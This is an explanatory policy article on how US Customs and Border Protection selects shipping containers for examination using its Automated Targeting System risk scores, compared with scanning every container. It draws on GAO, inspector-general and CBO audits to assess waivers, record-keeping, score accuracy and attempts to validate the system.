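# Risk-based cargo targeting versus scanning every container

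## What does it mean to check a shipping container?

A shipping container is a steel box of standard size that a factory can pack and seal once. Ships, trains and trucks can then carry it across the world without anyone touching the goods inside. Most American imports arrive by sea, and much of that cargo is in containers. The closed box also suits smugglers, who have used it to move drugs, weapons and people. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials began to worry that a nuclear weapon could arrive in one. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported no known case of this in *Supply Chain Security* (2012).

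Customs services cannot open every container, so they have two broad alternatives. Under risk-based targeting, officials collect data about every shipment, use it to estimate which ones are most likely to hold something illegal or dangerous, and examine mainly those. Under full scanning, every container goes through detection machines. The United States uses targeting. Congress ordered full scanning in 2007, but the order has never taken effect.

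US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), an agency of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), selects and examines the cargo. GAO counted about 13.4 million containers arriving at US seaports in fiscal 2011. In 2016, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) study *Scanning and Imaging Shipping Containers Overseas* put the yearly number at about 12 million. CBP's archived page *Cargo Security and Examinations* lists more than 11 million by sea, plus 11 million by truck and 2.7 million by rail. Even the lowest sea count is about 30,000 containers a day, or one about every three seconds.

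### From the factory to the port gate

Workers pack a container at a factory or warehouse and close its doors with a seal, normally without a CBP officer present. CBP instead runs a voluntary program, the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism. Importers, carriers and other companies agree to meet minimum security standards, such as the proper use of seals, and in return CBP examines their cargo less often. CBP staff should visit a new member within a year of certifying it and review it again every four years. These visits and reviews check the company, not any particular container. According to GAO's *Maritime Cargo Security* (2025), the program had over 10,000 member companies in 2023, and they brought in 51 percent of imported cargo. GAO's *Maritime Cargo Security* (2022) reports that pandemic travel limits left 4,779 visits and reviews overdue at the end of 2020. Companies still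 waiting for their first visit remained eligible for less frequent examinations.

At least 24 hours before a container is loaded onto a ship, the carrier must send CBP the cargo manifest electronically, and the importer must send ten more items of data, including the country of origin. CBP's software, the Automated Targeting System (ATS), applies a set of weighted rules to these data and adds up a risk score for the shipment. CBP officers known as targeters then review the shipments with medium and high scores. At this stage, the data come largely from the companies, and no customs officer has looked at the container.

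The first physical check may come at the foreign port. CBP runs the Container Security Initiative with host governments, and the 61 participating ports handle 72 percent of US-bound cargo by volume. CBP officers at these ports ask the host country's customs service to scan high-risk containers with imaging and radiation equipment and to open any whose results look suspicious. If the host declines to open a container, CBP can issue a "do not load" order, which keeps it off the ship, or flag it for examination on arrival.

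How much checking happens abroad therefore depends on local conditions. CBP's officers left Shanghai and Shenzhen in 2021, and visa restrictions kept the agency from replacing them. Staff in the United States took over targeting for both ports, and examinations moved to the American ports of destination. At Tanjung Pelepas in Malaysia, examinations stopped in April 2020 and had not resumed by June 2022. Officers told GAO that they had used electronic research and their own experience, instead of examinations, to resolve any potentially high-risk shipments there.

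CBP runs ATS again as new information arrives during the voyage. Generally within 48 hours of leaving the last foreign port, the carrier must send a stow plan showing where each container sits on the vessel. It must also report events such as loading and unloading. The stow plan helps CBP spot containers that are not on any manifest. Coast Guard staff at CBP's National Targeting Center in Virginia told GAO that they often find such containers and alert the port of arrival because they do not know what is inside.

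At the US port, officers image the high-risk containers that nobody examined abroad, along with others that targeters pick and some that CBP selects at random. If the image shows an anomaly, the container may go to a centralized examination station, where CBP staff unload and inspect the contents. If they find contraband, they seize it; otherwise, they release the cargo. On its way out of the port, the container passes through a radiation portal monitor, a drive-through detector that doesn't produce an image. The 2007 order would move both the imaging machines and the radiation monitors to the foreign port, so that they could detect a serious threat before it reached the United States.

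### The kinds of check and how many containers get each

Officials, auditors and journalists use "screen", "scan", "inspect" and "examine" loosely. This matters because the checks differ enormously in how many containers they reach and in what they can find.

Screening means judging a shipment's risk from data about it, without touching the container. Imaging means taking an X-ray or gamma-ray picture of the closed container, using what official papers call non-intrusive inspection (NII) equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Non-Intrusive Inspection Equipment to Counter Illicit Drug Flows* (2025), a vehicle drives under a fixed machine, or a mobile machine passes over the vehicle, and officers then review the image. They look for cargo that seems dangerous or does not match the manifest. If the image raises a suspicion, someone usually has to open the container to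 confirm or dismiss it.

A radiation portal monitor detects only radiation, so cocaine and rifles will not set it off. Some models can also identify the radioactive material, which is useful because some harmless goods, such as ceramic tiles, are naturally radioactive.

Under the 2007 order, scanning a container means putting it through both imaging equipment and radiation detection equipment. GAO uses the word for either one alone, while CBO uses "scan" only for radiation detection and "image" for the use of imaging equipment.

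A search means opening the container and looking through its contents by hand. An examination means imaging or searching a selected shipment. CBP defines examination more broadly, in a definition quoted by GAO, to include a "non-intrusive review of documents or cargo", so a shipment can count as examined even if nobody has gone near the container.

| Check | Share of US-bound sea containers | Source |
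|---|---|---|
| Screening | All | GAO, 2022 |
| Radiation portal monitor | About 99 percent | GAO, 2012; GAO, 2022 |
| Imaging, fiscal 2011 | 4.13 percent | GAO, 2012 |
| Imaging, 2016 | About 5 percent | CBO |
| Imaging, fiscal 2024 | About 2 percent | Congressional Research Service |

The share of containers imaged has apparently fallen by half or more since 2016, from 4.13 percent of 13.4 million (about 550,000) to 2 percent of 11 million (about 220,000). The exact size of the drop is uncertain because these figures come from different documents, which may count differently, and the latest one is a round number.

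Testifying to Congress for CBP, Sabatino (2026) reported a newer total of over 17 million sea containers, rail cars and vehicles scanned by large imaging systems in fiscal 2025, but gave no separate number for sea containers. If these systems still scanned about 2 percent of sea containers, those containers made up little more than 1 percent of the total.

The share of containers that CBP searches is harder to determine. Chirls writes in *Mid-term money-saver*, a 2026 trade-press article, that CBP "physically inspects" 3 to 5 percent of containers at ports. That is more than the share imaged in fiscal 2024, so the figure probably combines imaging and searches or dates from earlier years. CBO describes CBP opening containers after suspicious images. If that is the usual order, CBP opens fewer containers than it images, and the share it searches is now below 2 percent.

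### What "100 percent" usually means

Official statements about container security often include the figure 100 percent, which is often accurate but seldom refers to imaging every container. In 2004, when critics complained that CBP inspected too few containers, the agency replied that it reviewed information on all of them, according to FreightWaves' *CBP says it reviews data on all incoming containers*. This kind of review is called screening. In the same statement, CBP called a dramatic increase in physical inspections after arrival "a waste of resources". Official claims that every container gets a radiation check are close to true, but radiation detectors cannot register most contraband.

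Another version applies the percentage to a smaller group. In a rebuttal from the same period, reproduced by Marine Link, the government said that 100 percent of containers "identified as posing a terrorist risk" went through X-ray and radiation equipment. The U.S. Code's *Screening and scanning of cargo containers* similarly requires DHS to screen 100 percent of arriving containers and to scan or search 100 percent of those it has identified as high-risk. A separate paragraph further down requires every container to be scanned before loading. A reader who sees only the heading of the first part, which mentions "100 percent" twice, could easily think that every container is already being scanned.

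CBP decides which containers count toward a target of this second kind. If it raised the score that counts as high risk, it would image fewer containers and still report 100 percent. In 2015 the agency set a goal of inspecting all "designated high-risk" commercial vehicles and containerized cargo, according to testimony that GAO gave in January 2026. GAO had found in September 2025 that CBP had not clearly defined its measures for inspection rate and cargo examination and had not reported results for them.

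### The chance of catching a threat

Coverage, the share of a flow that receives a given check, is only part of what matters. To catch a threat, officers must first select its container and then find the threat when they examine it:

chance of catching a threat = chance that its container is selected × chance that the examination finds it

Suppose smugglers send 100 containers with drugs in them, CBP selects 50 percent of these for imaging, and officers recognize the drugs in 80 percent of the images. CBP then catches 40 of the containers (0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40). Of the 60 that get through, 50 were not imaged and 10 were imaged but wrongly cleared by an officer.

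In the same example, imaging all 100 containers would raise the catch from 40 to 80 if inspectors read the images with the same skill. Reading the images perfectly, without changing which containers are selected, would raise it only to 50. Smugglers can lower the chance of selection by making a shipment look ordinary on paper, or they can try to hide the contraband from the scanner. The Congressional Research Service mentions reports that traffickers may wrap drug packages in carbon paper and foil to hide them from basic X-ray detection.

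A container may be checked at both a foreign port and a US port, but the two checks are not independent, because CBP's targeters at both rely on ATS. If the checks were independent and each caught 40 percent of threats, 36 percent (0.60 × 0.60) would get past both. In practice, a container with a harmless-looking record is likely to get past both for the same reason. Radiation monitors are an exception, because almost every container goes through one regardless of its score. Whether a monitor check catches nuclear material depends almost wholly on whether the monitor registers it.

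The chance of selection in the formula applies to a container that holds a threat, and it may be very different from the chance for an average container. If CBP imaged 2 percent of containers at random, it would select 2 percent of the dangerous ones and, with 80 percent detection, catch 1.6 percent. Targeting is worth the trouble only if it catches a larger share.

Two rates describe how well a score separates dangerous shipments from harmless ones. The true positive rate is the share of dangerous shipments marked as high risk, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless shipments marked as high risk. Dividing the first by the second gives the lift. A lift of 1 means the score does no better than chance.

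Suppose 100 of 100,000 shipments hold a threat. That is far more than anyone expects for nuclear weapons, but it keeps the numbers whole. ATS marks 20 of the 100 as high risk, a true positive rate of 20 percent, and also marks 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless shipments, a false positive rate of 2 percent. The lift is 10. If CBP images only the marked shipments, and officers recognize 80 percent of the threats they see, it catches 16 of the 100 while imaging about 2 percent of the flow. To catch as many threats as imaging every shipment would, with equally skilled officers, ATS would have to mark all 100. At the same false positive rate, that requires a lift of 50.

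In practice, targeters can clear a high-scoring shipment after further research or select one with a low score. The rates are also hard to measure. According to GAO's 2012 audit, CBP calculates both from shipments it has examined, based on whether the examination found a threat. Neither rate includes threats in unexamined containers, and a shipment is recorded as harmless if officers miss the threat in its image. Examining a random sample of shipments, regardless of score, can correct for the first error but not the second.

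## How does a risk score decide which shipments are examined?

CBP introduced ATS in 1999. The software scores shipments rather than containers. A shipment is one lot of cargo that one shipper sends to one recipient. When CBP targets a shipment that fills several containers, it may examine all of them or only some. When the targeted shipment shares a container with others, officers may examine other companies' goods as well. GAO reported in a 2015 audit that about 12 million shipments arrived in 12.6 million containers in fiscal 2013, an average of roughly one container per shipment.

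### The data behind the score

In its early years, ATS relied mainly on the manifest, which the carrier compiles from its own descriptions of the cargo. The 24-hour rule, which dates from 2002, requires the manifest to be filed 24 hours before loading. The manifest is a weak basis for judging risk. GAO wrote in its 2012 audit that by 2004 terrorism experts, people in the trade and CBP's own port inspectors had told it that the manifest was among the least reliable or useful sources for targeting.

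CBP tried to fill the gap in January 2009 with the "10+2" rule. The importer must provide ten data elements that describe the goods and identify the companies in the supply chain. The carrier provides the other two: the stow plan and the container status messages, which include whether a container is full or empty. According to GAO's 2025 report, a carrier must send CBP each status message within 24 hours of entering it in its own tracking system. CBP did not build the new data into its targeting rules until early 2011, two years after the 10+2 rule began.

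Importers also file entry documents so that CBP can assess duties, and they can do so several days after the cargo has landed, even after it has left the port. The additional data in these documents can raise a low or medium score above the high-risk threshold or lower a high score below it. If a score rises that late, a senior CBP official told GAO, CBP must resolve the risk before it releases the shipment from the warehouse.

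ATS merges all these filings into one record per shipment and compares it with other government data. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update* lists law enforcement, intelligence and other enforcement records among these data. The main risk factors are how familiar the parties are, the route and addresses, past violations, intelligence, and high-risk goods, according to CBP's reply in *Cargo Targeting and Examinations* (2010), an audit by DHS's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General.

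### Rules, weights and bands

Among its many rules, ATS has a group called the maritime national security weight set, which looks for signs of terrorism. This set includes strategic and tactical rules. A strategic rule looks for a general threat or a suspicious relationship among data in one or more records. CBP tests these rules repeatedly before using them. A tactical rule is based on specific intelligence and usually looks for particular entries in the data. For example, if an informant named a supplier and a port, CBP could write a tactical rule that flags shipments with both. CBP can generally add or change such a rule in time to act on the tip.

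ATS adds a rule's weight to the score only when the shipment's record contains that rule's risk factor. Some rules check for possible matches with known terrorists or for earlier violations of US law, and others check for incomplete data, such as a missing address. CBP then classes the total score as low, medium or high risk.

DHS treats the details as sensitive, so this example is invented, including its rules, weights and thresholds. Suppose 50 points make a shipment medium risk and 100 make it high risk. A container of furniture is waiting at a foreign port, and its score changes as the importer files more data.

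| Invented rule | Before loading | After a correction | After entry documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's name resembles one on a watch list | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| An address is missing | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Importer has never used this route | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Importer is a certified trusted trader | 0 | 0 | −40 |
| **Total** | **105** | **80** | **40** |
| **Band** | **High** | **Medium** | **Low** |

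The importer supplied a missing address, which took 25 points off the score, and later proved its trusted status, which took off another 40. The shipment is now low risk, even though its contents are the same and the possible watch-list match remains. By the same logic, a smuggler's false record might trigger no rules and score zero if every field is filled in and it lists an established importer and an ordinary route.

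CBP revises the weight set from time to time. In 2007 it made 22 rule changes and switched off several rules. For the large 2011 update, it held a conference of targeters and other experts, then designed five versions. It chose between the two that used the new 10+2 data and reflected current information about countries of interest. GAO found that CBP's supporting analysis dealt mainly with workload, meaning how many shipments each version would mark as high risk. CBP could not document that the chosen version was better at finding dangerous shipments than the other finalist or the version it replaced.

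Officers must deal with every high-risk shipment, so any change in the rules affects their workload by changing how many examinations are mandatory. In fiscal 2008, updated rules produced fewer mandatory examinations, targeters did not select enough additional shipments to make up the difference, and CBP missed its target for the share of containers imaged.

### What targeters do with the score

ATS automatically puts high-risk shipments on hold. An Advance Targeting Unit, a group of targeters at or near a US port, then usually decides what to do next. A unit may cover several ports in its region. It reviews every medium-risk and high-risk shipment, and must keep the high-risk ones on hold for examination unless it finds grounds for a waiver.

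CBP policy allows two kinds of waiver. A standard exception covers a category of shipment listed in the policy, though CBP keeps the categories secret. An "articulable reason" is any other specific explanation of why the shipment is not a security risk, and the port director or a deputy must approve it. In the furniture example, if a targeter discovered that the supplier's name was only similar to one on the watch list, that would be an articulable reason to waive the examination, even at 105 points.

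Seeing which rules contributed to a score helps targeters check it. They may find, for example, that a medium score came from a clerical error. They also search the web, look up companies in a commercial database of business records, and consult State Department visa and passport data on foreigners connected with a shipment. They can leave notes in ATS for colleagues elsewhere. The National Targeting Center covers the whole country, and its staff search daily for shipments that could contain weapons.

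For its 2012 audit, GAO visited six targeting units that together handled about 60 percent of maritime shipments. Targeters at all six described the score as a starting point and said their decisions depended on further research. Five of the units used searches in ATS to make sure someone reviewed every shipment before it arrived, including those with low scores. Most of these reviews must be brief, because the busiest seaport in GAO's later audit received about 4.4 million shipments a year, or 12,000 a day.

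Targeters may also select low-risk and medium-risk shipments, and CBP expects them to do so. A targeter who knows of a recent seizure might search for other shipments with the same commodity or country of origin. Targeters at one unit told GAO that more automation could do harm by making less use of their knowledge of the cargo at their own ports.

Based on the available figures, high scores appear to account for only a minority of examinations. In fiscal 2011, CBP imaged about 550,000 containers. From fiscal 2009 to 2013, an average of 11.6 million shipments arrived each year, and ATS marked less than 1 percent of them, or fewer than 116,000 a year, as high risk. If a high-risk shipment filled one container on average, high-risk shipments made up at most about a fifth of the containers imaged. Targeters selected many of the rest for other reasons, including suspected drugs. Some ports also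 imaged containers by a fixed pattern, such as every seventh one off a ship, and a separate program selected shipments at random to measure compliance with security and trade laws.

So the score sets a minimum requirement. Officers must deal with a small group of shipments, but they choose most of the others to examine. Their judgment is therefore important, especially since the score has missed most of the threats that examinations later found.

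### Trusted traders and examinations abroad

A shipment is more likely to get a low score if the company belongs to CBP's trusted-trader program, the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (C-TPAT). According to GAO's 2015 audit, a shipment's score can fall below the high-risk threshold late in the process, when entry documents confirm that the company is a member. CBP reasons that lower scores for members let it spend more of its time on companies it knows less about.

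It is difficult to tell from the number of times CBP has caught members whether they deserve this trust. In January 2026, GAO reported that 480 members, about 4 percent of the total, had been involved in some 2,200 security incidents from fiscal 2020 through 2024. Just under half of the incidents involved drugs. Those 2,200 incidents were only about 1 percent of all recorded incidents in the cargo supply chain, while members brought in more than half of US imports by value. This comparison may make members look safer than they are, because CBP examines their cargo less often, so it has fewer chances to find anything, and its data leave out incidents that members reported themselves. Value is also a poor measure of how many shipments a company sends.

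GAO also found that CBP did not respond consistently when a member was involved in an incident. In one case from 2021, CBP took no action, and the member was involved in dozens more incidents before CBP suspended it two years later. Any reduction in a member's risk score is justified only if CBP withdraws trusted status when a company stops deserving it. If CBP responds slowly, the reduction stays in place and members become more attractive to smugglers.

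The Container Security Initiative, which began in 2002, moves some examinations to foreign ports. Because companies may file their data as late as 24 hours before loading, CBP's officers there may have only about a day to research a shipment, make a request to the host country's customs service and get a result.

Officers abroad can recommend a waiver, but only a targeter in the United States can request one. Targeters in the United States can also ask the director of the cargo targeting center for a "do not load" order if neither research nor an examination abroad can resolve a serious concern.

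### What happened to the high-risk shipments

Two audits found that CBP could not account for every shipment in the high-risk group, even though the group is small and its treatment is mandatory.

The DHS Office of Inspector General looked at high-risk shipments that arrived between October 2006 and March 2008, when ATS put 362,179 of nearly 21 million shipments, or 1.7 percent, above the threshold. The auditors took a random sample of 391 high-risk shipments from seven ports and asked for proof that officers had examined each one or waived the examination. CBP had no adequate proof for 57 of them, just under 15 percent (the audit prints 17 percent). CBP blamed corrupted software, images that it could not retrieve, and officers who had failed to record their work. Only nine of the 57 cases came after CBP tightened its policy in May 2007. The auditors checked only the records, so they did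 not measure how well officers had carried out the examinations.

According to CBP data in GAO's 2015 audit, officers examined more than 90 percent of high-risk shipments from fiscal 2009 through 2013. The rest, fewer than about 11,600 a year, were recorded as either waived or neither examined nor waived. GAO visited four targeting units that seemed to issue waivers especially often and reviewed 80 of these shipments with the staff, 40 from each category.

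| What GAO found | Of 40 recorded as waived | Of 40 recorded as neither |
|---|---|---|
| Waived, as recorded | 28 | 0 |
| Examined or waived, but officers did not record it properly | 3 | 7 |
| Examined or waived, but ATS did not link the record to the shipment | 0 | 5 |
| Neither examined nor waived | 2 | 2 |
| Score not high on arrival, or high only after entry documents | 5 | 16 |
| Carrier had deleted the shipment, which never came | 2 | 10 |

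CBP's records were correct for only 30 of the 80 shipments, but most of the errors made CBP look worse than it was. The records listed as high risk 33 shipments that never arrived or did not have a high score on arrival. Another 15 had received an examination or a waiver that CBP had not recorded correctly. Only four had received neither an examination nor a waiver.

These counts do not give a national error rate, because GAO did not choose the shipments at random and deliberately included deleted shipments and late high scores in the second group. Across CBP's full data, those two kinds of error accounted for 48 percent of the shipments listed as neither examined nor waived and 8 percent of those listed as waived. CBP separately counts targeted cargo that leaves a port without authorization or examination. That count was far lower than the number of high-risk shipments listed as neither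 examined nor waived, which again suggests that many of the apparent gaps were errors in the records. But it could be too low, because it depends on ports noticing and reporting the cargo.

The waivers themselves are a more serious concern because CBP policy listed the standard exceptions without defining them, and the four units had developed their own definitions from experience. Units could therefore treat the same kind of shipment differently, holding cargo that policy meant to exempt or releasing cargo that they should have examined. Some targeters did not know about a 2007 memorandum on how to record articulable reasons, so they chose the wrong option from a menu in ATS. Neither CBP nor GAO could easily count the waivers that rested on an officer's own reasoning, although the policy called for using these waivers "judiciously". GAO confirmed that officers had issued the 28 genuine waivers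 in its sample, but it did not establish whether the containers were safe.

CBP's internal checks were unlikely to reveal these problems. Port directors inspected their own records, using at most 20 shipments for each question, and the limit was generally the same for large and small ports. CBP then calculated compliance from the number of worksheets with at least one error, so a port with one error in 20 shipments counted the same as a port with 20 errors, and ports counted equally whatever their size. The compliance rate was above 93 percent in both the 2011 and 2012 rounds, and CBP responded by holding the checks every two years instead of every year. DHS accepted GAO's recommendations to define the exceptions, explain how to record waivers, improve the samples and calculate compliance by shipment, and planned to finish by June 2015.

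Poor records can also affect future scores, because CBP uses the results of past examinations to refine its rules. The DHS Office of Inspector General found inconsistencies in the results officers entered. It also found that officers still used a 1999 guide to drug searches and decided for themselves how much cargo to check. If an officer opens too few boxes and records that a shipment was clean, CBP may wrongly conclude that the rule flagged it by mistake.

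### Machine learning in the scoring software

The audits describe a system of rules that people write and weight. CBP now says that it also uses artificial intelligence to assess cargo, but it has published little about how this affects the security score. In slides for a customs meeting in Korea, CBP (2025) stated that AI identifies high-risk shipments "with greater accuracy than traditional methods" and listed software that detects unusual patterns in trade data and predicts smuggling attempts. The slides contain no accuracy figures and do not mention ATS, so they are weak evidence that machine learning has improved the score or is even part of it. In January 2026, Sabatino still named ATS, advance shipping data and law enforcement intelligence as CBP's means of identifying high-risk shipments before arrival.

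According to GovWin's *DHS Artificial Intelligence Efforts Sustain Momentum and Funding*, a market analysis for government contractors, CBP's fiscal 2026 budget added $732,000 for AI to improve its models for targeting drug smuggling. The same budget provided $137 million for a national platform that would make data from imaging machines available to AI models, among other uses. By these figures, CBP is spending far more on handling images than on this change to how it selects shipments, although other spending on targeting may appear elsewhere in the budget.

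Other recent projects concern trade enforcement. SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Customs Ramps Up AI Investment in Push to Sharpen Enforcement* describes a two-year partnership between CBP and Tru Identity, a company that automates trade compliance, to streamline the entry of goods and strengthen national security. In August 2026, Fortune's *Trump trade enforcers deploy AI in tariff evasion crackdown* covered a White House report on illegal transshipment, in which traders send goods through another country to disguise their origin. The report identified more than 40 countries as having elevated risk and announced "Detective Border", an AI tool to help CBP find such shipments. International Trade Insights' *Detective Border* said the tool was still under development. A tool that is good at spotting Chinese goods with false origins would not necessarily be good at finding drugs or weapons, because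 the signs in the data may be quite different.

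## How well does the score pick out shipments that hold a threat?

Only one pair of accuracy figures for ATS appears to be public. CBP calculated them in the summer of 2012, and GAO published them in its audit that October. They cover shipments that officers examined from summer 2011 through spring 2012. ATS had scored as high risk 6.3 percent of the shipments in which officers found a potential threat and 3.6 percent of those in which they found none.

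The first figure is the true positive rate. The other 93.7 percent of shipments with a potential threat had a medium or low score, so CBP would have missed them if it had examined only high-risk shipments. The second figure is the false positive rate.

### What a high score adds

The lift is 6.3 / 3.6 = 1.75, meaning a shipment with a threat was 1.75 times as likely to have a high score as one without.

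GAO did not report the share of examinations that found a threat, so suppose it was 1 in 100. Under CBP's two rates, 100,000 examined shipments would then divide as follows.

| Score | Threat found | No threat found | Total | Share with a threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 63 | 3,564 | 3,627 | 1.74 percent |
| Medium or low | 937 | 95,436 | 96,373 | 0.97 percent |
| **All** | **1,000** | **99,000** | **100,000** | **1.00 percent** |

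About 1.7 in 100 shipments with a high score hold a threat, compared with 1 in 100 of all shipments. For shipments with lower scores, the rate is only slightly below 1 in 100. Officers would find 63 threats in the 3,627 high-risk shipments. If they picked the same number at random from all 100,000, they would find about 36.

The calculation works for any starting chance *p*:

chance of a threat, given a high score = 0.063*p* / (0.063*p* + 0.036(1 − *p*))

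When threats are rare, a shipment with a high score is about 1.75 times as likely to hold a threat as the average shipment. If 1 in 10,000 shipments held a threat, the chance for a shipment with a high score would be about 1.75 in 10,000.

The score is still useful when an officer has time to examine only one of two otherwise similar shipments, because the one with the high score is the better choice. But CBP also uses the score to decide which shipments it must hold, and a lift of 1.75 is weak grounds for treating a shipment just above the threshold so differently from one just below it. The rule is justified only if the score identifies terrorists better than it identifies whatever CBP counted as a threat in these figures.

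The lift is also less precise than it looks, because GAO reported the percentages without the number of threats used to calculate them. If officers found 300 threats, 6.3 percent would be 19 shipments, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the true positive rate would run from about 3.5 to 9 percent, or a lift between 1 and 2.5. The 300 is a guess, but there is some reason to think the number was small. GAO examined the score's performance again in a July 2017 audit and left out calendar 2012 because that year had too little data for a statistically confident measurement.

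Given the two rates, between 3.6 and 6.3 percent of all examined shipments must have had a high-risk score, and the share must be close to 3.6 percent if most examinations found nothing. So about 19 of every 20 shipments were examined for some other reason.

### The shipments that nobody examined

Both rates leave out unexamined shipments, including high-risk ones whose examination CBP waived, so they miss any threats those shipments held. Waivers were uncommon nationally but common at some ports. According to DHS OIG (2015), the Houston seaport processed 7,192 high-risk shipments in fiscal 2013, not counting one category of exempt cargo, and left nearly 60 percent of them unexamined.

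Leaving out unexamined shipments makes the true positive rate look much better than it is. As GAO reported in 2015, CBP examined more than 90 percent of high-risk shipments but only a few percent of the rest. Officers were therefore far more likely to find and count a threat if the shipment had a high score.

The effect on the lift depends on how good targeters are at choosing among shipments with lower scores. The next table uses the 100,000 examined shipments in the table above to estimate the score's accuracy across the whole flow. The estimates assume that officers examined every high-risk shipment and 5 percent of the harmless shipments with lower scores, and that they found every threat in the shipments they examined. In the first column, officers also examined 5 percent of the dangerous shipments with lower scores, so targeters did no better than choosing at random. In the second,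 targeters had some skill, and officers examined 15 percent of those dangerous shipments.

| | No skill: 5 percent examined | Some skill: 15 percent examined |
|---|---|---|
| Threats with a high score | 63 | 63 |
| Threats with a lower score, found | 937 | 937 |
| Threats with a lower score, whole flow | 18,740 | 6,247 |
| True positive rate, whole flow | 0.34 percent | 1.0 percent |
| False positive rate, whole flow | 0.19 percent | 0.19 percent |
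| **Lift** | **1.8** | **5.4** |

In both cases, ATS gives a high score to 1 percent or less of the dangerous shipments, far below the published 6.3 percent. The lift, however, may be higher than published. Skilled targeters find many threats in low-scoring shipments, and CBP's method counts each one as a miss for ATS. The method therefore understates the score's lift more when the targeters are better.

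The 5 and 15 percent figures are invented, so neither column estimates how ATS actually performs. Only a random sample could show directly which is closer to the truth.

### The score without the targeters

CBP's figures measure only the score, which is one part of targeting. A threat in a medium-risk shipment counts as a miss, even though CBP policy requires a targeter to review every such shipment and that review may be why officers found the threat. GAO did not split the 93.7 percent into medium and low scores, so it is unclear how many of these shipments ATS had sent to a targeter.

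Most of the threats turned up in shipments without a high score, but this doesn't show that targeters are better than ATS. In the example of 100,000 examinations, officers examined 27 times as many of these shipments as high-scoring ones, and each examination was less likely to find something. Officers chose some of them at random or by a fixed pattern, which probably lowered the average success rate, so the targeters' own rate could be higher or lower than that of the score. GAO's audit doesn't give the figure that matters most for security, which is the share of all threats that ATS and the targeters select between them.

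The targeters GAO interviewed were generally satisfied with ATS. Those at one unit said it helped them focus, and staff at two units found the scores useful for balancing their workload. Their comments are good evidence that ATS helps people organize their work, but much weaker evidence that the scores are accurate, since targeters seldom learn what was in the containers they let through.

### No real cases to learn from

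To measure how well a test detects something, researchers normally try it on known cases. CBP has none, because nobody has ever found a terrorist weapon in a cargo container. The consulting firm that designed CBP's accuracy measures in 2006 therefore used substitutes it called "proxy positives". These were shipments with signs of materials or behavior that the firm believed resembled those of a terrorist shipment in physical attributes, magnitude and intent. GAO noted that there was no way to validate the substitutes.

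The score could be better or worse at finding terrorists than at finding these substitutes. Some of its rules flag matches with known terrorists, and an ordinary smuggler would be unlikely to trigger them. But a group able to get a nuclear weapon might prepare its paperwork more carefully than most smugglers and ship through a company with a clean record. CBP officials acknowledged the problem to GAO. In 2012 they had working groups redefining "national security" and reconsidering what should count as a threat in a container. The work was due to finish in April 2013.

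Staged attacks can supply some of the missing cases. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2004), a statement to Congress, criticized CBP for not testing ATS adequately. ABC News ran the only two known simulations, in 2002 and 2003, without CBP's knowledge. According to GAO, the network sealed depleted uranium in a lead-lined pipe, put the pipe in a suitcase and shipped it in a container, to imitate the smuggling of highly enriched uranium. CBP targeted the container both times. Officers took a gamma-ray image, saw nothing unusual and did not open the container.

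CBP therefore selected the container in both tests, but its officers failed to detect what was inside. In CBP's accuracy measures, a high score for either container would have counted as a false positive, because officers found no threat. Two tests are far too few to estimate a rate, and GAO did not specify whether CBP chose the containers because of their scores or a targeter's judgment.

### Attempts to check the score, 2004 to 2012

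GAO's 2004 statement listed four practices that experts recommend for a model like ATS: outside review, varied sources of data, simulated attacks and random inspections. CBP already had a random inspection program, the Supply Chain Stratified Examination, and intended to compare its results with those of ATS inspections. GAO found problems with the program's methods and recommended a random sample that officers could not waive. DHS called GAO's report generally constructive and gave dates for corrective action.

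GAO's *Cargo Container Inspections* (2006) reported that CBP planned to examine 30,000 randomly selected shipments in fiscal 2006 under its Compliance Measurement Program. CBP still could not compare the results with those of targeted inspections because it had no computer system that combined the two sets of data.

CBP could have learned a lot about ordinary contraband from a sample of that size. If 1 in 1,000 shipments held some, officers would have found about 30 cases. CBP could then have divided the success rate of high-risk examinations by that of random ones, which approximates the lift when threats are rare. But the sample would have been nearly useless for nuclear weapons. Finding none in 30,000 shipments would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a rate above about 1 in 10,000. In a flow of 11 million, that rate would still mean 1,100 weapons a year.

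A contractor completed a peer review of ATS in April 2005. The contractor praised CBP's staff and layered approach but could not evaluate the system's overall effectiveness because CBP lacked the data and systems needed to do so. CBP set a schedule for acting on the contractor's recommendations but missed about half of the dates.

CBP officials cautioned GAO against judging a targeting rule by the flagged containers that held no weapon. They argued that terrorist shipments may be very rare, so a sound rule might find nothing until someone sends a weapon. That is a fair point, but a useless rule would also find nothing, so CBP needed substitutes or simulations to tell the two apart.

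In July 2005, CBP hired consultants to develop performance measures. The consultants delivered the method in April 2006, after delays over security clearances, office space and access to computers. It produced the two rates that CBP still used in 2012, under different names, and a "relative performance factor" that compared ATS with random selection. In August 2006, GAO judged the method good enough to assess the score and provide a baseline, but advised CBP to interpret the results cautiously because of gaps in the data.

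By 2012, GAO considered all of its 2004 recommendations on risk management and modeling implemented. The table lists four of them with their status in March 2006.

| Recommendation | March 2006 | What CBP eventually did |
|---|---|---|
| Get an outside review | Completed, but with no measure of effectiveness | Hired consultants to measure performance |
| Take a mandatory random sample and compare it with ATS results | 30,000 examinations planned, no comparison | Used a statistically valid sample; from 2008, recorded examination findings in ATS |
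| Simulate attacks | No program of tests | Ran about 26,000 mock shipments through ATS by May 2007 |
| Monitor effectiveness | Measures in draft | Adopted the consultants' measures but did not apply them regularly |

The 26,000 mock shipments were computer records. They could show whether ATS reacted to patterns that CBP had thought of, such as an address linked to a suspect, but not whether a real attacker's records would contain those patterns or whether officers would find the weapon. In 2004, terrorism experts had suggested covert simulations using probable methods of attack, which would have tested more of the process.

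The consultants' measures were of little help when CBP updated the weight set in early 2011. CBP chose the new version largely on the basis of workload, then waited 18 months to measure the version's accuracy, although its own plan called for a check every quarter. In the summer of 2012, staff did a single assessment and divided the results into quarters. CBP had already decided by then to hold a conference on the next update, so the results played no part in that decision. Officials told GAO that staff had not always been available for assessments since the consultants' contract ended in July 2011.

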